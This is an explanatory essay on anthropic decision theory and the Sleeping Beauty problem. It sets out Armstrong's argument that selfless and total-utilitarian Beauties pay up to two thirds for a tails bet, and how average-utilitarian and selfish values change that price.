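# Anthropic decision theory on the selfless and total-utilitarian Sleeping Beauty

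## The Sleeping Beauty problem and the bet on tails

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about how to reason when you do not know where or when you are. A fair coin determines whether researchers wake a sleeper once or twice, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. On waking, she must say how confident she is that the coin landed heads. Some philosophers answer 1/2 and others 1/3. Winkler, in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, estimated that about a hundred articles had been written on the problem. It is still unresolved, and Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, built a new mathematical framework to compare the competing answers precisely.

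In a November 2011 post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and decision theory, Stuart Armstrong suggested avoiding the dispute by asking how much Beauty should pay for a bet on tails, rather than what she should believe. The answer depends on what she values. If she cares only about a cause, or about the summed welfare of all her copies, Armstrong argued that she should pay up to two thirds of the prize, the same as someone who gives heads a probability of 1/3. Such puzzles are called "anthropic", which here means only that they involve reasoning from one's own existence or position.

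### The experiment

Elga (2000) posed the problem in the form that philosophers have debated since, in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Robert Stalnaker named it, having learned of such examples from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) sets out the days as follows:

Beauty knows the whole procedure and goes to sleep on Sunday. The researchers have tossed a fair coin and do not tell her the result. They wake her on Monday morning without telling her the day, then put her back to sleep at the end of the day. If the coin landed heads, that is her only waking. If it landed tails, they give her a potion that erases her memory of Monday and wake her on Tuesday, again without telling her the day. After her last waking, she sleeps forever. In some versions they wake her on Wednesday, which makes no difference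 to the puzzle.

When Beauty wakes, she could be in any of three situations that she cannot tell apart: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. Elga notes that the problem does not require a real amnesia drug, only that Beauty believes the set-up is as described.

Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, describes a variant called Incubator that omits Sunday. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a coin and creates either one person or two, in separate rooms. In Bostrom's version, tails produces the single person, and the rooms are dark so that the occupants cannot see whether their beards are black or white. Armstrong swaps the sides of the coin to match Sleeping Beauty, so that heads produces one person and tails two, and makes the two identical. The arithmetic is the same as before, with rooms in place of days, but there is no earlier Beauty who could think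 the experiment over in advance and decide how her later selves should behave. Armstrong uses "copies" for both the two people in the rooms and the Monday and Tuesday wakings of one woman.

### One half or one third

Halfers argue mainly that Beauty learns nothing by waking up. On Sunday her credence in heads (her degree of belief, expressed as a probability) was 1/2. She already knew then that she would wake at least once however the coin landed, so waking rules out neither outcome, and her credence should stay at 1/2.

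The thirder asks Beauty to imagine repeating the experiment many times. In the long run, about a third of her wakings follow heads and two thirds follow tails, because tails produces twice as many. She cannot tell which kind of waking this is, so she should give heads a probability of 1/3.

Elga's own argument for 1/3 does not rely on repeating the experiment. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, Monday and Tuesday would feel the same to her, so she should find them equally likely. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2. The researchers wake her on Monday either way, so they could just as well toss the coin that night, and she would then be thinking about a fair coin that has not been tossed yet. Monday-heads and Monday-tails are therefore equally likely too. Since all three situations are equally likely, her credence in each should be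 1/3.

Both answers generalise into rules for anthropic reasoning. The halfer's rule is the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, you start with each possible world's non-anthropic probability, the one an outside observer would give it (here 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails). You then treat yourself as a random pick from the observers who exist in that world. The second step requires a "reference class", which defines who counts as a fellow observer. Armstrong includes only the Beauties who wake in the experiment.

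Thirders use the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which Beauty reasons as if she were randomly selected from all the observers she might be, across all possible worlds. Worlds with more such observers therefore get more weight. Each of the three wakings belongs to a world with a non-anthropic probability of 1/2, so under SIA all three are equally likely.

| Beauty's credence on waking | SSA (halfer) | SIA (thirder) |
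|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads in total | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Monday in total | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Heads, after learning that it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The last row is awkward for the halfer. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, standard updating raises her credence in heads from 1/2 to (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3. If the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, she is then two-thirds confident that a fair coin is about to land heads. The thirder avoids this but must explain why Beauty's credence drops from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she has received no evidence that rules out any possible world and nothing has yet tampered with her memory. Elga accepts the drop and attributes it to her changed position in time. On Sunday the day had no bearing on the coin for her, but it does when she wakes, because if it is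 Tuesday the coin must have landed tails.

Armstrong describes the stalemate as a clash of three intuitions: that heads has probability 1/2 when Beauty wakes, that it has probability 1/2 once she knows it is Monday, and that she should update in the standard way. The three cannot all be true, and most of the literature is about which one to give up.

Bostrom and Armstrong use "SIA" differently. For Bostrom, SIA is only the principle that your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. In the incubator, with Armstrong's coin, this raises the probability of tails to 2/3 but leaves open which room you are in. SSA then splits the 2/3 evenly between the two rooms. Armstrong uses "SIA" for both steps together, which Bostrom called SSA and SIA combined, because most people in the discussion now use the term that way.

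### The coupon

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic Decision Theory III*, turned the puzzle into a decision by adding a bet. Every time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails, and she must decide the most she should pay for it. Armstrong assumes that her utility is linear in money, so a small gamble is worth its average return to her.

Suppose to begin with that she thinks only about the coupon in front of her and pays £x for it. After heads she is down £x. After tails she is up £(1 − x). A halfer's expected gain in pounds is

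(1/2)(−x) + (1/2)(1 − x) = 1/2 − x,

so she should buy at any price below 50p. A thirder's is

(1/3)(−x) + (2/3)(1 − x) = 2/3 − x,

and she should buy at anything below about 67p. At a price of 60p the two part company, since the halfer expects to lose 10p on the coupon and the thirder expects to gain nearly 7p.

Beauty knows that she will be offered the bet twice if the coin lands tails. This calculation leaves that out, so her betting behaviour may not reveal her beliefs as directly as it seems to.

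### Decisions that come in pairs

If the coin lands tails, Beauty buys either on both days or on neither. The Monday Beauty and the Tuesday Beauty have the same memories, reason the same way and face the same question, so they make the same choice. Even if they could choose at random, both would settle on the same odds. Armstrong calls such decisions linked. In general, a linking is any restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents could make, and here the restriction is that the choices match.

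Whether Beauty may take the link into account depends on her decision theory, and the two standard ones disagree. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent counts only what her act causes. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she also counts what her act is evidence for, even if she does not cause it. The two theories can differ in the prisoner's dilemma, where two people in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the two people are identical, a causal decision theorist still defects, reasoning that her choice cannot affect the other person's, while an evidential decision theorist cooperates, reasoning that her double will almost certainly do whatever she does.

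Beauty's purchases work the same way. Buying a coupon on one day does not cause her to buy one on the other, because the potion erases her memory, so she ignores the other purchase if she follows CDT. If she follows EDT, she counts it. Her credence in tails therefore does not by itself determine how much she will pay for a coupon. Armstrong points out that a halfer who follows EDT generally makes the same choices as a thirder who follows CDT. The halfer considers heads and tails equally likely but counts two purchases under tails, while the thirder counts only one purchase but assigns tails a higher probability.

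### Whose money is it?

Counting both purchases also makes sense only if the Beauty who is deciding cares about what the other one gains or loses, and amnesia makes that less obvious than usual. Armstrong asks whether the Monday Beauty would give up one piece of chocolate so that the Tuesday Beauty could have three. It is even less obvious that two strangers in an incubator would care about each other's gains and losses.

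Armstrong argues that identical people can want different things. His example is two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. They accept the same sentence but would fight on opposite sides, because "my" refers to a different country for each of them. The goals of two copies of Beauty who both think "everything to me!" differ in the same way.

This is why Armstrong separates several idealised kinds of agent. A selfless Beauty is indifferent to everyone's welfare, including her own, and wants only to advance some cause. Armstrong's examples are increasing the number of paperclips, enhancing shareholder value and awaiting the Messiah. The 2017 paper renames her "non-indexical". An indexical is a word like "I" or "here" whose reference shifts with the speaker. Her goal contains no such word, so all her copies share it. They value money only because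 they can spend it on that goal.

Altruists, by contrast, care about welfare but differ in how they combine it. A total utilitarian values the sum of everyone's welfare, while an average utilitarian values that sum divided by the number of people. If two copies are the only people in existence and each gains a pound, the total utilitarian counts a gain of two pounds and the average utilitarian counts a gain of one. Either kind of altruist may care about only some people. For example, a copy-altruistic Beauty weighs her copies' welfare equally with her own but may not care about the welfare of anyone else, such as Cinderella.

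That leaves the selfish Beauty, who does not value any other version of herself, whether in the next room or separated from her by the memory loss. She is the hardest case to define, because even an egoist has to care about some future person as herself, and copying makes it unclear which one.

### Where the approach came from

The idea of replacing the probability question with a choice predates Armstrong's posts. Dai (2001) proposed it in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, a mailing-list post from that February, prompted by the difficulty of choosing a reference class. Dai imagined a machine oracle without consciousness that answers questions so as to maximise some measure of social welfare. It finds every instance of itself considering the same question, works out what would happen if they all gave a certain answer, and picks the answer with the best results. Dai argued that a person betting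 on a coin can do the same without asking how probable heads is. Jacques Mallah objected on the list that one would still need to know how much weight the heads-experiences and the tails-experiences carry, which is for practical purposes a probability. Dai held that anthropic reasoning cannot be separated from a decision theory, since nothing constrains beliefs that never affect an action.

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, developed the proposal into what became updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent is a program that chooses its response to an input by tracing the consequences in every place where it receives that input. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent does not first revise the probabilities of the worlds based on what it has seen. A 2010 LessWrong post, *Another attempt to explain UDT*, summarizes the idea for someone who wakes without knowing whether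 it is Monday or Tuesday: "You're all your copies at once."

In 2011, Armstrong spent three weeks looking for a new theory of anthropics before concluding that UDT already contained one, provided that the agent's utility function included her attitude to her copies. The six posts of the *Anthropic Decision Theory* series followed daily from 1 to 6 November, and the third covers the selfless and total-utilitarian Beauties. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a revised version as a technical report in 2017. Armstrong's announcement, *Publication of "Anthropic Decision Theory"*, describes the theory as a part of UDT applied to anthropic problems, where it can be justified with fewer and more natural assumptions.

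Under anthropic decision theory (ADT), Beauty chooses as if she controlled all the linked decisions, weighs the worlds by their non-anthropic probabilities, and judges the results by her own utility function. Halfers and thirders can both accept these probabilities, since neither doubts that the coin was fair. Choosing as if she controlled all the linked decisions is more contentious, and a causal decision theorist will want a reason for it.

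## Why a selfless or total-utilitarian Beauty pays up to two thirds

Armstrong's argument starts on Sunday, when Beauty knows what day it is and can still plan for both wakings. A plan she adopts then affects both Monday and Tuesday, so even a causal decision theorist will count two purchases after tails. In *Anthropic Decision Theory III*, Armstrong works out the best plan and then argues that a consistent Beauty will follow it when she wakes.

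### The plan on Sunday

Suppose that Beauty is selfless. Her goal need not be a nice one. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory*, allows her to devote her life to hugging sick orphans or to drowning kittens, as long as she puts it above any thought of herself. On Sunday she considers whether her later selves should buy the coupon at £x. After heads they buy one coupon, which pays nothing, and the cause loses £x. After tails they buy two, each costing £x and paying £1, and the cause gains £2(1 − x). Since the coin is fair, the expected gain in pounds is

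(1/2) × 2(1 − x) + (1/2) × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive whenever x is less than 2/3.

| Price of one coupon | Result after heads | Result after tails | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50p | −50p | +100p | +25p |
| 60p | −60p | +80p | +10p |
| 66⅔p | −66⅔p | +66⅔p | 0 |
| 70p | −70p | +60p | −5p |

A thirder would also pay two thirds for a single coupon, but this calculation uses only the coin's probability of 1/2, not Beauty's credence on waking. She bets at two to one because she buys twice as many coupons after tails.

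Armstrong uses an axiom of temporal consistency to show that Beauty will carry out her plan when she wakes. Under this axiom, if an agent has the same knowledge and preferences at two different times, the earlier version will never give up anything of value to change the later version's decision. Suppose the price is 60p and Beauty will refuse it when she wakes. On Sunday she expects that refusal to cost her cause 10p, so she would pay 5p to anyone who could make her later selves buy. The axiom rules out that payment, so the woken Beauty must buy.

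Armstrong defends the axiom by arguing that if an agent's preferences change predictably, other people can exploit her by trading with her before and after the change. Armstrong adds that the axiom is implicit in von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which is part of the standard foundation for maximising expected utility.

### When the winnings do not add up

The calculation treats a gain of 80p as twice as useful as a gain of 40p. Armstrong assumes this for simplicity, but the price depends on it. Suppose, in an example that is not Armstrong's, that the cause needs 50p to post one letter and has no use for any gain beyond that, while every penny it loses does a penny's worth of harm. At a price of 60p, Beauty's two coupons earn 80p after tails, but only 50p of that is useful, and she loses 60p after heads. On average, buying does 5p worth of harm. The most she should pay is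 therefore 50p, which is the halfer's price, even though she is just as selfless as before and still counts both purchases.

In another case Armstrong describes, Beauty takes her winnings as textbooks, which she must read immediately. A week after the experiment, she wakes again and uses what she has learned for her cause. After tails, the potion erases what she read on Monday. Only Tuesday's reading survives, so tails is worth (1 − x) instead of 2(1 − x), and she again pays at most 50p.

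A more general criticism is that a sensible gambler does not maximise expected money. Abramowitz (2025), in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, lets Beauty stake any fraction of her wealth at even odds, once before she goes to sleep and again at each waking. She maximises her expected wealth by staking everything every time. She then finishes with either eight times her original wealth or nothing, and if she keeps repeating the experiment she will eventually go bankrupt.

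Abramowitz instead has Beauty maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth. Her best policy is then to bet nothing on Sunday and a third of her wealth on tails at each waking. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets, the fraction of wealth to stake at even odds is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, so a stake of one third corresponds to a probability of 2/3 for tails.

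So thirder-like betting requires the second bet after tails to count in addition to the first, but it does not require utility to be linear in money. In Abramowitz's version, a second win multiplies wealth that the first win has already increased. In the textbook case, the second purchase adds nothing because the potion has destroyed what Beauty gained from the first.

### Whether waking brings new information

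Temporal consistency applies only if Beauty has the same knowledge on Sunday as when she wakes, and a commenter on *Anthropic Decision Theory III* denied that she does. The commenter imagined a world that contains a trillion person-days if the coin lands heads and a trillion and one if it lands tails. One of those days is Beauty's Sunday whichever way the coin lands, so finding that it is Sunday gives her almost no evidence about the coin. But the experiment takes up one day after heads and two after tails, so finding herself in it favours tails by about two to one. If Beauty has evidence when she wakes that she lacked on Sunday, she can choose differently without being inconsistent.

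Armstrong responded by changing the axiom so that the earlier Beauty will never give up anything of value to change the later Beauty's conditional decision, meaning the "mapping from information to decision". So on Sunday she chooses a rule, such as "if I wake up and someone offers me the coupon for 60p, I buy it". Whatever she learns by waking is already an input to the rule, so it no longer matters whether waking counts as evidence.

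This does answer the commenter, but the new axiom requires more than the old one. Usually the extra requirement is harmless. If you are going to learn something tomorrow, you can decide tonight what to do in each case, and standard updating will lead you to the same choices. With amnesia, updating can lead to choices that differ from the plan. A halfer who considers only the coupon in front of her will refuse to pay 60p on waking, although on Sunday she wanted her later selves to accept. Someone who thinks that a rational person should act on her present evidence, whatever she planned earlier, can reject Armstrong's axiom. But she must then admit that on Sunday she would pay to commit her later selves to the plan.

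The commenter's view is no threat to the price itself, since odds of two to one on tails are the thirder's.

In the 2017 version of the paper, Armstrong replaces temporal consistency with anthropic diachronic consistency ("diachronic" means across time). Roughly, if an agent's later copies share her preferences, they should decide as she would have committed them to decide. The new principle makes the role of planning explicit and applies even when she will have several later copies, a case that ordinary principles of consistency over time do not cover.

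### Copies with no earlier self

The incubator variant has no Sunday Beauty to make a plan. Armstrong first extends consistency to copies who are not earlier and later versions of each other, so that two copies with the same knowledge and preferences will not give up anything of value to change each other's decisions. This is not enough to determine a price, because there is still nobody outside the rooms to weigh heads against tails.

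The 2011 post fills the gap with an "outside agent" axiom, which applies to a group of identical agents with the same knowledge and preferences. Under the axiom, one more copy of these agents, with the same information, would never give up anything of value to change the others' decisions. This extra copy can take the role of the Sunday Beauty, and since she does the same calculation, she reaches the same price of two thirds.

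Armstrong concedes that some readers will find this too strong, because in anthropic reasoning you cannot simply assume that adding or removing a copy makes no difference. For a halfer it can make a difference to what she believes. Suppose that an extra copy exists however the coin lands, that she belongs to the halfer's reference class, and that the occupants of the rooms know they are not her. After heads, one observer in two is in a room, and after tails two in three are. The halfer's credence in heads, once she finds herself in a room, is then

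(1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 3/7,

down from 1/2. Anyone who bases her bets on such credences has a reason to deny that the extra copy is irrelevant.

Armstrong therefore offers a second form of the axiom that does not add anyone. Under this "total agent" axiom, identical agents with the same knowledge and preferences decide as if they were a single agent who controls all their linked decisions. Armstrong considers the two forms equivalent and the second more intuitive, since the copies go through the same reasoning and are in one sense "literally the same agent". They choose as they would if they could all coordinate without learning how many of them there were. They must not learn the number because it would reveal how the coin had landed.

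The total agent version of the argument is easier to accept but less explicit about probabilities. An agent who controls every purchase still has to decide how likely tails is. The outside copy assigns tails a probability of 1/2 because she would exist however the coin landed, and the total agent pays up to two thirds only if she also uses 1/2. A thirder who counted both purchases under tails would pay more.

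In 2017 Armstrong put the step in terms of "irrelevant outside details". If two situations differ only in something outside the experiment, and the difference does not affect the agents' choices, the probabilities of the worlds or the value of the outcomes, the agents should decide the same way in both. An earlier Beauty who plays no further part is such a detail, so the price should be the same in the incubator as in the original experiment. This is still a substantive assumption, and the halfer above can object to it. But it is easier to judge than the outside agent axiom, because you can ask directly what the missing Beauty contributed.

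### The causal decision theorist's objection

A causal decision theorist can accept the arithmetic but still object to linking the copies' decisions. One copy's purchase does not cause the other's, so the theorist can ask why either copy should take credit for both.

Armstrong distinguishes linked decisions from coincidental ones. If Beauty sees a twenty-pound note on the pavement, she will pick it up, and so would a random passer-by. But if she left it, her copy would leave it too, while the passer-by would still pick it up. To avoid a debate about causes and counterfactuals, Armstrong restates the point in terms of programs. Two identical deterministic algorithms always produce the same output from the same input. An algorithm that knows it has such a duplicate can assume their outputs will match when it chooses, and the assumption will still be true.

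That makes it reasonable for Beauty to believe that the copies will match. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still say that a match she does not cause should not affect her choice. Armstrong replies by asking what she would want her copies to do. If she could commit them in advance, she would have them buy at 60p, because the commitment would cause every purchase. Buying is therefore the better policy by her own standards.

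The reply is strongest in the original experiment, where Beauty could have committed herself on Sunday. In the incubator, a causal decision theorist can agree that a commitment would have been useful but still object that she never made one and that buying now causes only one purchase.

If she is also a thirder, she will still pay two thirds, because her credence in tails makes up for the purchase she leaves out. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study the general form of this idea in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, looking for reasonable beliefs about one's own location that make causal decision theory agree with the best policy chosen in advance. They start from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second box behind. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking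 both boxes, since the money is already there or not. But if you might be a simulation the predictor is running to find out what you will do, taking only the closed box could cause the predictor to fill it.

### Adding up welfare instead of serving a cause

A total utilitarian adds up the gains and losses of everyone holding a coupon. In the incubator, one person loses £x after heads, and two people gain £(1 − x) each after tails. The expected total is again 1 − 3x/2, so she pays up to two thirds. Tails also creates an additional person, whose life may be good or bad, but that person exists whether or not anyone buys a coupon, so the value of that life doesn't affect the price she will pay.

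Armstrong's next post, *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011), lists what each result depends on. In the original experiment, consistency is enough for both the selfless and the total-utilitarian Beauty. In the incubator, both results also need the outside agent or total agent axiom.

Diminishing returns can lower the selfless Beauty's price without changing the total utilitarian's. The 50p limit on useful gains lowered the selfless Beauty's price because both coupons paid into the same cause. If each person in the incubator can instead benefit from at most 50p, the total utilitarian still pays up to two thirds, because at that price each of the two people gains only 33p after tails.

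In the 2017 version, a machine offers the bet, so no one else's welfare enters the calculation. If a human sold the coupon and paid out on it, that person would lose exactly what the Beauties gained, and a total utilitarian who valued everyone's money equally would be indifferent to the bet at any price.

Beauty will pay up to two thirds if she is copy-altruistic, whether or not she cares about anyone else. When the seller is a machine, only her copies gain or lose, so her attitude to anyone else doesn't affect what she will pay. Even if Snow White were the seller, a copy-altruist who did not care about Snow White would still pay up to two thirds.

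### Agents who are almost identical

All of the axioms above require the agents to have the same preferences. Anthropic decision theory applies more broadly because it requires only that the agents' decisions be linked. Unlike a halfer, an agent who follows it does not need to choose a reference class beforehand, because the links determine whose decisions count.

But how does she know which decisions are linked, if the agents differ slightly? Armstrong considers two selfless agents, one of whom also dislikes trading and suffers a penalty worth 5p if she buys. The expected returns from buying are as follows:

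| Price | Belief about the decisions | Agent without the penalty | Agent with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60p | Not linked | −10p | −15p |
| 60p | Linked | +10p | +5p |
| 66p | Linked | +1p | −4p |

At 60p, both agents refuse if they think their decisions are independent, but both buy if they think their decisions are linked. Armstrong calls a linking self-confirming when the agents make it true by all believing in it and doing what is best given that belief. At 66p the linking is not self-confirming, because one agent would buy and the other would refuse if they both believed in it. They therefore treat their decisions as independent, and both refuse. Above two thirds the linking is self-confirming again, since both agents would refuse even if they believed in it.

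By the same arithmetic, the linking first fails at about 63p, where the agent with the penalty stops wanting to buy. A 5p difference between the agents therefore lowers the highest price at which both buy by just over 3p.

A situation can have more than one self-confirming linking. Armstrong notes that causal decision theory has its own, and that in many situations another is strictly better for every agent. Sometimes no single linking is best for everyone, and the agents would have to negotiate. The 2017 version does not address this problem. It also leaves open what happens at prices up to 5p above two thirds when an agent may value the trade at 5p more or less than the others. Agents with different valuations would then prefer different linkings, and it is unclear whether they should choose one before or after learning their own valuation.

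Armstrong also suggests that in practice it would be more useful to consider the probability that two decisions are linked, but does not develop the idea. Suppose a selfless Beauty's decision to buy raises the probability that the other copy buys after tails by q. Using the coin's odds, her expected gain from buying at price x is (1/2)(1 + q)(1 − x) − x/2, so she should pay up to (1 + q)/(2 + q). This limit is 50p if the decisions are independent, 60p if q is one half, and two thirds of a pound only if the other copy is certain to follow her.

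## How other values change the price

The Beauties who pay up to two thirds all count the second coupon after tails as a second gain. Armstrong argues that whether Beauty bets like a thirder or a halfer depends only on how the copies value each other's goals. If so, changing Beauty's values should change her price, even if the coin stays fair and her copies' decisions stay linked.

### Dividing by the number of people

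*Anthropic decision theory I* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the average utilitarian the slogan "We must increase per capita GDP" and the total utilitarian "Every happy child is a gift to the world".

Suppose that an average utilitarian is in the incubator and nobody else exists. If the copies buy at £x, the average falls by £x after heads. After tails, two people gain £(1 − x) each, so the average rises by £(1 − x). Her expected gain is

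(1/2)(−x) + (1/2)(1 − x) = 1/2 − x,

and she pays up to 50p, as a halfer would for a single coupon. She knows that her copy will buy too, but dividing by two cancels the second purchase. The result needs no new axiom, because average utilitarian copies all want the same thing.

Valuing the average is stranger in the original experiment, where both wakings belong to one woman. Armstrong suggests a case where it makes sense, similar to the one with the textbooks. Beauty eats her winnings as chocolate and values only remembering the pleasure a week later. If the coin lands tails, the potion erases her memory of Monday's chocolate, so only Tuesday's matters to her.

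Most average utilitarians also care about people outside the experiment. Suppose that there are Ω of them, that they exist however the coin lands, and that the bet does not affect them. The population is then 1 + Ω after heads and 2 + Ω after tails. Buying changes the average by −x/(1 + Ω) after heads and by 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) after tails, and these balance when

x = (2 + 2Ω)/(4 + 3Ω).

| Other people she cares about (Ω) | Highest price |
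|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 (50p) |
| 1 | 4/7 (about 57p) |
| 10 | 11/17 (about 65p) |
| Very many | approaches 2/3 |

An average utilitarian who cares about eight billion other people will bet like a thirder. One extra person hardly changes the number of people she divides by, so two gains count for almost twice as much as one. She bets like a halfer only if she averages over her copies alone or if no one else exists.

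Halfers have a similar problem with the reference class. Suppose that it includes the Ω bystanders and that Beauty knows she is not one of them. After heads, one of the 1 + Ω observers is in a room, and after tails, two of the 2 + Ω are, so finding herself in a room is evidence for tails. Her credence in tails is then (2 + 2Ω)/(4 + 3Ω), the same as the average utilitarian's price. With one bystander, her credence is 4/7 in tails and 3/7 in heads, as it was for the halfer when an extra copy joined the experiment.

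A halfer has to decide who counts as an observer like her, which Armstrong considers closely analogous to an average utilitarian having to decide whose welfare goes into the average. The average utilitarian's problem seems easier to accept, since people can at least reflect on whom they care about, whereas nothing in the experiment determines where a halfer's reference class ends. It is still odd that the price of a coupon should depend on how many strangers there are.

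Armstrong explains the doomsday argument, that under SSA humanity is likely to die out much sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests, in the same way. Suppose that human survival and some unrelated event each have a probability of one half, and that survival would double the number of people who ever live. An average utilitarian offered either a pound if humanity survives or a pound if the unrelated event happens will choose the second, because a pound raises the average only half as much if humanity survives. She seems to be betting on doom, although she still gives survival a probability of one half.

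### The selfish Beauty

Selfish copies do not share a goal, so the consistency axioms do not apply to them. In 2011, Armstrong instead worked out what they should pay by comparing them with average utilitarians. A selfish Beauty who buys at £x loses £x after heads and gains £(1 − x) after tails, and she is indifferent to what her copy gains. An average utilitarian has the same gains and losses. Armstrong's axiom of isomorphic decisions requires agents to decide alike in two situations with the same setup, possible linked decisions and resulting utilities. The selfish Beauty should therefore pay up to 50p, the only answer the 2011 series gave for her.

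In *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* (2014), a LessWrong user called Beluga argued for a price of two thirds instead. In Beluga's argument, each of the incubator's two cells already contains a gnome before the coin toss. A person appears in both cells after tails, but in only one after heads. A gnome who sees a person appear therefore has ordinary evidence for tails and raises its probability of tails to 2/3. If the gnome wants whatever the person in its cell wants, it will advise a selfish person to pay up to two thirds, and Beluga saw no reason for her to ignore that advice.

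A commenter simplified this by calculating the best advice before the toss. Nobody will appear in the gnome's cell with probability 1/4, someone will appear after heads with probability 1/4, and someone will appear after tails with probability 1/2. The expected gain is (1/4)(0) + (1/4)(−x) + (1/2)(1 − x) = 1/2 − 3x/4, which is positive when x is below 2/3.

Armstrong thought the gnomes contributed little, but accepted that Beluga had found something the 2011 comparison left out. The comparison covered only how well off people are in worlds where they exist, while Beluga's argument also depends on how they value worlds where they do not.

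The 2017 paper therefore has two selfish Beauties. Armstrong calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and they are identical apart from their labels. Both exist if the coin lands tails, but only one exists if it lands heads, and each is equally likely to be that one.

A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about her own particular body, so she is indifferent to what happens if only Snow White exists. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty also ignores Snow White after tails, but if only Snow White exists, she values Snow White as herself because their minds are identical. She would happily use a teleporter that destroyed her and built an exact copy elsewhere, but the physically selfish one would refuse. The table shows what buying at £x is worth from Sleeping Beauty's point of view.

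| Values | Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists (1/4) | Heads, only Snow White exists (1/4) | Tails, both exist (1/2) | Expected value | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 1 − 3x/2 | 2/3 |
| Average utilitarian | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |
| Psychologically selfish | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |
| Physically selfish | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 2/3 |

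The physically selfish Beauty reaches two thirds without counting anyone else's coupon, because she is twice as likely to exist and win after tails as to exist and lose after heads.

The physically selfish agent's expected value is half the total utilitarian's at every price. This doesn't change the most she should pay, but it matters when values are mixed. An agent who gives equal weight to average and total utilitarian values should pay up to 60p. If physically selfish values replace the total utilitarian ones, the limit is about 57p (4/7 of a pound).

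Defining selfishness through hatred of one's copy runs into the same ambiguity. Before settling on two definitions, Armstrong had objected to Beluga that selfishness is an even mixture of total utilitarianism and this hatred. A hater pays nothing for the coupon, since after tails her own gain and her copy's cancel out, so the mixture should pay less than two thirds of a pound. But the mixture's price depends on how the hater feels about a world in which only her copy exists and loses money. If she regards the copy as herself, she counts its loss as her own, and the mixture pays 50p. If she regards the copy as her enemy, the loss pleases her, her expected value is zero at any price, and the mixture pays two thirds of a pound.

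These definitions suit the incubator better than the original experiment, where Monday's and Tuesday's Beauties share a body. A Beauty who identified with her body would care about both days, and would pay two thirds for the same reason as a total utilitarian. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept. He would rather infer a useful notion of identity from an agent's preferences than infer the preferences from a notion of identity.

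### Can the axiom carry the selfish case?

Both selfish results in the 2017 paper depend on a version of the 2011 axiom, which Armstrong renamed "irrelevant inside details". This axiom makes the psychologically selfish Beauty decide like the average utilitarian, and the physically selfish Beauty, once her utilities have been doubled, decide like the total utilitarian.

A causal decision theorist can object to this axiom too, because it relies on linked decisions. Armstrong replies that selfish agents could think of the axiom as a deal that they would all want everyone to keep. It is not obvious what they would gain from such a deal here, since a copy's purchase neither helps nor harms them.

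Manfred, a commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post, gave another argument against the axiom. Suppose a coin is tossed twice. The incubator creates one person after heads-heads, tails-heads or tails-tails, and nobody after heads-tails. As before, there are two possible winners for every possible loser, and each faces the same choice for the same stakes. But the two winners are now in different possible worlds, so an average utilitarian no longer divides their gains by two. Her expected gain is (1/4)(−x) + (1/2)(1 − x), so she pays up to two thirds. Manfred concluded that the axiom, as then stated, was false because it treated the two arrangements as equivalent.

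Armstrong responded with a stricter requirement that the two situations have the same setup, including the same possible worlds with the same number of people in each.

The new condition rules out the counterexample, but it is hard to see why a selfish person should care whether someone who means nothing to her is in the next room or in a different possible world. If she is psychologically selfish, she pays two thirds of a pound when the possible winners are in separate worlds and 50p when they are in the same one. If she is physically selfish, she pays two thirds of a pound either way. This seems to me to favour the physical definition, though not decisively.

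### When Beauty learns her room number

Wei Dai raised a different problem in the same discussion. Suppose a selfish Beauty in the incubator learns that she is in Room 1, which is occupied however the coin lands. How much should she pay for a ticket worth £1 on heads?

Armstrong gave two answers, depending on whether she keeps to her commitments. Before she knows her room, she can commit to buying at £x if it turns out to be Room 1. After heads she gains £(1 − x). After tails there is an even chance that she is in Room 2 and pays nothing, so the commitment costs her £x/2 on average. It is worth making at any price below £2/3. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, she stops caring about Room 2 and stands to lose the full £x after tails, so without the commitment she pays at most 50p. Armstrong thinks the news has changed her preferences as well as her information. If she does not keep to her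 commitments, other people may be able to exploit her.

Before she knows her room, a bookmaker sells her the heads ticket for 65p and promises a refund if she is in Room 2. If she learns she is in Room 1, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 55p. She loses 10p in Room 1, whichever way the coin landed, and breaks even in Room 2. A small side bet on the room number can spread the loss so that she loses money in both rooms.

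A physically selfish Beauty avoids this problem. She would pay 50p for the heads ticket in Room 1 whether she decides before or after hearing the number, because she cares about the same body throughout. The objection therefore applies to the selfish Beauty of 2011, who averages over the people she might turn out to be.

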